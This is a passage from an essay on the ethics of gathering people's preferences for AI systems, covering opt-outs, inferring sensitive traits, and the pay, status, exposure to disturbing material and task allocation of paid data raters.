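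ChatGPT users who turn off training keep their chat history, according to OpenAI. Gemini users who turn off "Keep activity" lose the connection to Google Workspace and the feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser, according to Google. Some of these features may need to store data to work, but the same setting also lets Google use saved chats for training. Someone who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to accept both the storage and the training. Under the GDPR, consent may not be freely given if a company demands it for data use that the service doesn't need. But this rule applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis, and Google relies on legitimate interests for training.

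Refusals can also mislead the developer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users want an assistant to remember their trips and 400 don't. People who dislike being remembered may also dislike answering questions, so suppose only 30% of the 400 answer, compared with 80% of the 600. The developer gets 480 answers in favour and 120 against, and concludes that 80% of users want the feature when the true figure is 60%. Asking ten times as many people would produce the same error. Without assumptions about the 400 who refused, the developer can conclude only that the share is between 48% and 88%.

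Asking the refusers again would narrow this range, but it would also weaken their right to refuse. The developer could instead give more weight to respondents who resemble the refusers in age or travel habits, but this works only if people who are alike in those ways also want the same thing. For a memory feature, a simpler solution is to leave it off for anyone who hasn't answered.

If refusing is difficult, people may give careless answers instead. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a ChatGPT user objects to testing replies for free and says they delete the chat whenever a comparison appears. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user says they often skip comparisons or pick a reply at random when short of time. These are only two complaints on a company forum. But random choices can do more harm than refusals, because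 the developer can count refusals but can't tell which choices were random.

### Asking or inferring

An assistant can avoid refusals by inferring what people want from their behaviour. This takes no effort from the user, and for small matters it may be more considerate than asking. Someone who has chosen an aisle seat on each of their last 20 flights would probably be annoyed to be asked which seat they prefer.

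When a system infers people's preferences from behaviour instead of asking, they can't refuse to answer, and they may not know there is a wrong inference to correct. The Belmont Report describes respect for autonomy as giving weight to people's considered opinions and choices. Behaviour is often a poor guide to these. For example, a person who orders sweets every night may be trying to stop. Inferences from other people's behaviour are least reliable for users with unusual tastes.

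Inference can reveal private matters too. An assistant might work out from clinic appointments and cancelled flights that someone is pregnant before they have told their family. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation, such as their spouse's name, has the same special protection as data that states it directly. A company therefore can't avoid the rules on sensitive data by inferring something instead of asking.

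Google says that Gemini, with Memory on, may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its replies. Users with access to the memory summary can read, correct or delete its contents, and can also ask "What do you know about me?" This gives them some of the control they would have had if Gemini had asked them first, but only after it has drawn its conclusions and if they think to look.

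For a seat or a hotel, inferring the preference and showing it to the user is usually better than asking. For health, religion or family matters, the assistant should generally ask first, explain why, and accept a refusal. Sometimes it doesn't need to infer or ask. For example, an airline's agent can list the available refunds, including one for a death in the family, and let the passenger decide whether to claim it, instead of trying to find out why they are cancelling.

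## What is owed to people paid to give their preferences

Paid raters answer questions for a living, so they can lose income if they refuse, whereas users can skip any of an assistant's questions they dislike. Pay makes up for some of the burden of answering, but it also gives the company asking the questions more power over raters.

### Who hires raters and what they earn

AI companies often buy ratings from data companies, which recruit and pay the raters, usually as independent contractors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of such an arrangement, in which data workers choose the outputs they prefer, evaluate outputs against broad criteria, and test models for safety weaknesses. Some raters also write the checklists that define a good answer. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers producing training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and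 Google, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*.

As models have improved, developers have needed raters who can spot a mistake in a contract or a diagnosis. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes a new market in which companies such as Surge AI, Turing and Mercor hire white-collar professionals to train models. Mercor, founded in 2023, was valued at $10 billion.

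The highest rate in the table below comes from advertisements that PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes. The US median comes from a survey of 160 data workers in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Two research projects, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) and *CrossNews-UA* (2025), published what they paid. The Kenyan figure is from a *Time* article that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites.

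| Work | Place and date | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training models in civil rights law | Advertisements, October 2026 | $400 an hour |
| Data work, mostly for contractors to large technology companies | US, 2025 | Median of $15 an hour |
| Labelling quotations for research | US and UK, 2025 | $12 an hour |
| Comparing two news articles for research | Rate based on Ukraine's minimum wage, 2025 | $0.26 per pair |
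| Making ChatGPT less toxic | Kenya, January 2023 | Less than $2 an hour |

These figures are examples, and averaging them would be misleading. An advertised rate doesn't show how many hours of work are available. A union helped run the US survey. Its median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Someone who spent 14 minutes on each pair of articles would have earned about Ukraine's minimum wage, which was $1.12 an hour.

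*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers frequently left out what raters were paid, and described their training for only 19% of tasks. The raters may have been paid and trained even where the papers don't mention it, but readers can't check.

An AI company can affect raters' pay without employing them. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, reports that large technology companies do this by pressing data companies to lower their prices, setting tight deadlines and moving contracts between suppliers. A developer that does this shares responsibility for what the raters are paid.

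### Whether raters are research subjects

Research participants have protections that ordinary workers lack, including review by an ethics committee. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, ask which raters count as human subjects under the Common Rule, the US regulations for research on people. The rule applies to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. A person is a human subject if, in research that aims at general knowledge, an investigator obtains information *about* them by interacting with them and uses it, or uses their identifiable private information.

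Some universities treat everyone who supplies data as a research subject, while others exclude people who only answer questions about things other than themselves. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned an ethics review or an exemption from one.

Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a worker from information that merely comes from the worker. Researchers often label data themselves when a project is small and hire people when it is large. Nobody thinks that researchers who label sentences are subjects of their own research, so the people they hire to do the same task aren't subjects either. If they were, every laboratory assistant who produced information for a study would be a subject of it.

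Suppose a rater reads that Sydney is the capital of Australia and changes it to Canberra. The correction is information about Australia, and a researcher could have made it, so the rater is a worker protected by labour law, which covers wages, safety and the employer's use of personal data. But if researchers compare how many errors raters catch with and without a deadline, the same correction becomes information about the rater, and the study needs ethics review.

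Suppose a rater reads two replies to someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home, and picks the one they find morally better. If researchers study how these choices vary with age or religion, the raters are clearly research subjects. The researchers owe them informed consent and the freedom to withdraw, as the Belmont principles require. The study may qualify for an exemption from full review, but the researchers can't grant the exemption themselves.

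The status of the second rater is less clear if a developer uses the choices only to train a model. A researcher could apply the developer's written policy in the rater's place but couldn't supply the rater's own moral view, so when the developer wants that view, the argument from symmetry no longer shows that the rater is just a worker. The Common Rule may still not apply, because many AI companies fall outside it and building a product may not count as research. Even so, it seems reasonable to tell these raters how the developer will use their views and let them skip a question without losing pay. They are still workers, so wage and safety rules should cover them too.

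Researchers can avoid ethics review by dividing a study in two. One team collects workers' answers and releases them without names, but doesn't analyse the workers. Another team then uses the released data to analyse the workers without contacting them. In one case, researchers used released datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a text. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the Common Rule to investigators who release such data. This change would not stop a single team from splitting its own work into two protocols, so they also want ethics committees to consider related studies together.

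Whether a rater counts as a research subject is a poor guide to the risk they face. Someone who spends all day provoking a chatbot into abusive replies may not be a subject, while someone who answers a harmless five-minute survey is. Kaushik and colleagues would use labour law to protect the person provoking the chatbot, rather than stretch the definition of a subject. But contractors have few of the protections that employees have. In July 2026, a proposed class action in California accused a company of misclassifying thousands of AI trainers as contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods (Morse, 2026, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*).

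A new treaty could help. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193 on platform work. It covers online tasks such as data labelling, and its safety and collective bargaining provisions apply to contractors too, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Governments must guarantee platform employees the minimum wage, but need only consider doing so for contractors. The United States voted against the convention. The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation* quotes the US representative as saying that independent contractors control their own work. The treaty takes effect in a country 12 months after that country ratifies it, provided at least two countries have done so.

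### Whether agreed pay settles what is owed

Scale AI says its contributors know their pay rate before they accept a task, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Someone who accepts $3 an hour presumably has no better offer. The developer had no duty to hire them, and hiring them seems no worse than leaving them without the job.

The usual reply is that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative if one side takes unfair advantage of the other's lack of alternatives. Suppose an hour of rating is worth $30 to the developer, and the rater's next-best job pays $2. At $3 an hour, the rater gains $1 and the developer gains $27. Splitting the gain equally would mean paying $16. But an equal split would pay $25 to a rater whose next-best job pays $20, so people with worse alternatives would still earn less for the same work.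 A minimum rate based on local living costs avoids this problem, although developers may move the work to places where the minimum is lower.

High pay raises the opposite concern, that it may be an undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people overlook a risk they would otherwise refuse. A lawyer paid $400 an hour to compare two contracts faces no serious risk, so the concern doesn't apply. It is more plausible when the material is disturbing, but lowering the pay would only compensate people less for the same risk. The developer should instead reduce the risk and describe the work honestly before anyone accepts it.

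Bonuses can be a worse inducement than a high hourly rate. Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier for the research collective DiPLab, said the platform had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which is one task about every seven minutes without sleep. Raters working at that pace get exhausted and have little time to form the preferences they give the developer.

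### Unpaid waiting and rejected work

Two-thirds of the workers in the US survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns an average of $11.76 an hour over the full 37 hours.

If tasks stay available for days, contractors are free to do something else while they wait, and a company could fairly argue that paying for idle time would reward people for logging in and doing nothing. If tasks appear without warning and go to whoever responds first, contractors can't do much else. The company could then announce the times in advance, or pay people for the hours it asks them to be available.

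Convention 193 doesn't directly address waiting time. Ruwan Subasinghe, the legal director of the International Transport Workers' Federation, argues that older ILO treaties already count the time employees spend at an employer's disposal as working time. Governments may not share his reading.

Refusing to pay for rejected work can be reasonable, since a developer shouldn't have to pay for random clicks. *CrossNews-UA* let annotators appeal, and paid $0.15 instead of $0.26 for rejected tasks that contained valid comments. It rejected some answers because they differed from the majority's. Rejecting answers for that reason may work when annotators judge whether two articles report the same event, but it is unfair when they are asked for their preferences.

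Suppose 80% of raters prefer one reply and 20% prefer the other. Three raters answer honestly, and the platform rejects an answer if both other raters disagree with it. A rater with the majority view loses their pay 4% of the time, and a rater with the minority view loses it 64% of the time. Raters will soon learn to report what they think others prefer. A developer can avoid this by checking attention with factual questions and paying for every preference from raters who pass.

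According to Human Rights Watch, Convention 193 lets workers request a written explanation of significant automated decisions, such as nonpayment, and a review that involves a human. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that collects workers' own accounts, had asked for reviews to cover partially completed tasks as well.

### Disturbing material

Raters who teach a model to recognise abuse have to read it. A report from GIZ (2026), the German development agency, lists mental trauma from disturbing content among the hazards of data work. According to UN News (2026), Ben Richards of UNI Global Union told a webinar that data workers describe mental health harms wherever the union speaks to them. These accounts show that the harm is real, but they don't establish how many raters suffer it.

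Companies have tried offering mental health resources, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). This support is useful, but it often comes after the harm. In the US survey, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer.

A developer can also show disturbing material to fewer people. Suppose three raters each read the same 1,000 passages, for a total of 3,000 readings, and the majority decides whether each passage is abusive. If the first two raters agree on 80% of the passages, a third opinion can't change the result for those, so its value of information is zero. Asking the third rater only about the other 200 reduces the total to 2,200 readings and gives the same labels.

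Raters should know what a task contains before they accept it, and be able to stop. This protects them only if declining doesn't reduce their future work. Rotating the task limits each person's exposure but exposes more people, so it makes most sense if the harm builds up with repeated exposure.

### What raters know about the use of their answers

A rater may not know which company's model they are training, or what it will do. In the US survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Some contracts also forbid raters from talking about their work, which makes it harder for them to compare pay or organise.

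Developers have some reason for secrecy, because describing the task could reveal an unreleased product. But withholding the client's name is easier to justify than withholding the purpose. A translator might be happy to improve a travel assistant but unwilling to train a replacement for translators, and they can decide whether to take the work without knowing who the client is.

Raters also reveal information about themselves. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries, alleging that up to 19 trackers on Outlier record details such as keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and said it disclosed its practices and obtained consent. It also said workers choose whether to turn on a separate tool that records screen activity for certain projects. A worker's consent is weak if refusing means having no work.

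The information can also spread further than a rater expects. Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). One allegation is that the company used recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

### When a system chooses the raters

Sending more questions to the most accurate raters gives the developer better data for the same money, but it also changes what people earn. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, share 40 hours of work a week at $15 an hour, so an equal split pays each of them $300. On ten test questions, Ana gets nine right and Ben gets seven. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, there is an 84% chance that Ana is more accurate. Thompson sampling assigns work in proportion to that chance, so it would pay her about $507 a week on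 average and Ben $93.

That is a large difference in income to base on two test answers. If both raters were 80% accurate, luck alone would produce a gap of at least two answers, in either direction, 39% of the time. Ben would then have few chances to improve his score. The same happens to a treatment that does badly early in an adaptive trial, but Ben loses income and may be unable to pay his rent. A minimum share of 30% would raise his income to $180, and a longer paid test period would make the scores more reliable.

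A system can also favour raters who charge less. If one person accepts $5 an hour and an equally accurate one asks for $15, a system that maximises answers per dollar sends all the work to the first. Others then have to lower their rates to get any work. As with the students and nurses, the efficient division can be unfair, and here it does the most harm to people who can't afford to refuse low pay.

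The choice of raters also affects whose preferences the model learns. An early Anthropic project sought out the most prolific workers on a crowdsourcing site, according to *Decoding Alignment*. All its raters were in the United States, 68% were White, and more than 70% had a university degree. The project didn't filter workers by how often they agreed with others. Such a filter would count unusual views as mistakes and gradually remove the people who hold them.

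A developer can reasonably send more factual questions to accurate raters, as long as the raters know how the system scores them and can challenge the result. For moral questions, the developer should decide in advance how many answers it wants from each group and keep to those numbers. Convention 193 requires companies to tell workers about automated systems that affect their access to work, and noyb has asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks.

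### Replacing raters with models

A developer can have one model judge another's replies, which spares people the work but also takes away their income. This can save a lot of money. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people read 41 papers and record how each had used human annotators, which cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €154 a paper. Processing nearly 2,000 papers with Gemini 3.1 Pro cost €8,300, or about €4 each.

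Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the model, because the people had settled their disagreements before producing the final labels. The model agreed with individuals' original answers 74.8% of the time. The other five models tested matched 63–75% of the final labels.

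This is good evidence that a model can replace much of the human work of extracting facts from documents, but weaker evidence about preferences. Zhang and colleagues used a model judge that usually agreed with human annotators, but those annotators were judging how tiring a conversation was for somebody else.

Average agreement can also hide the loss of minority views. Suppose again that 80% of people prefer one reply and 20% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time. A model that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 80% of the time, so it seems to represent people better than another person would, even though it never agrees with anyone in the minority.

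The case for replacing people with models is strongest for disturbing material, where a model can label the obvious cases and leave people only the doubtful ones. Workers who lose work this way should get notice and full pay for the hours they were promised, because being spared an unpleasant job doesn't help someone who has no other job. Because moral views can change, developers should keep asking people about them, including some people whose answers the model predicts badly.
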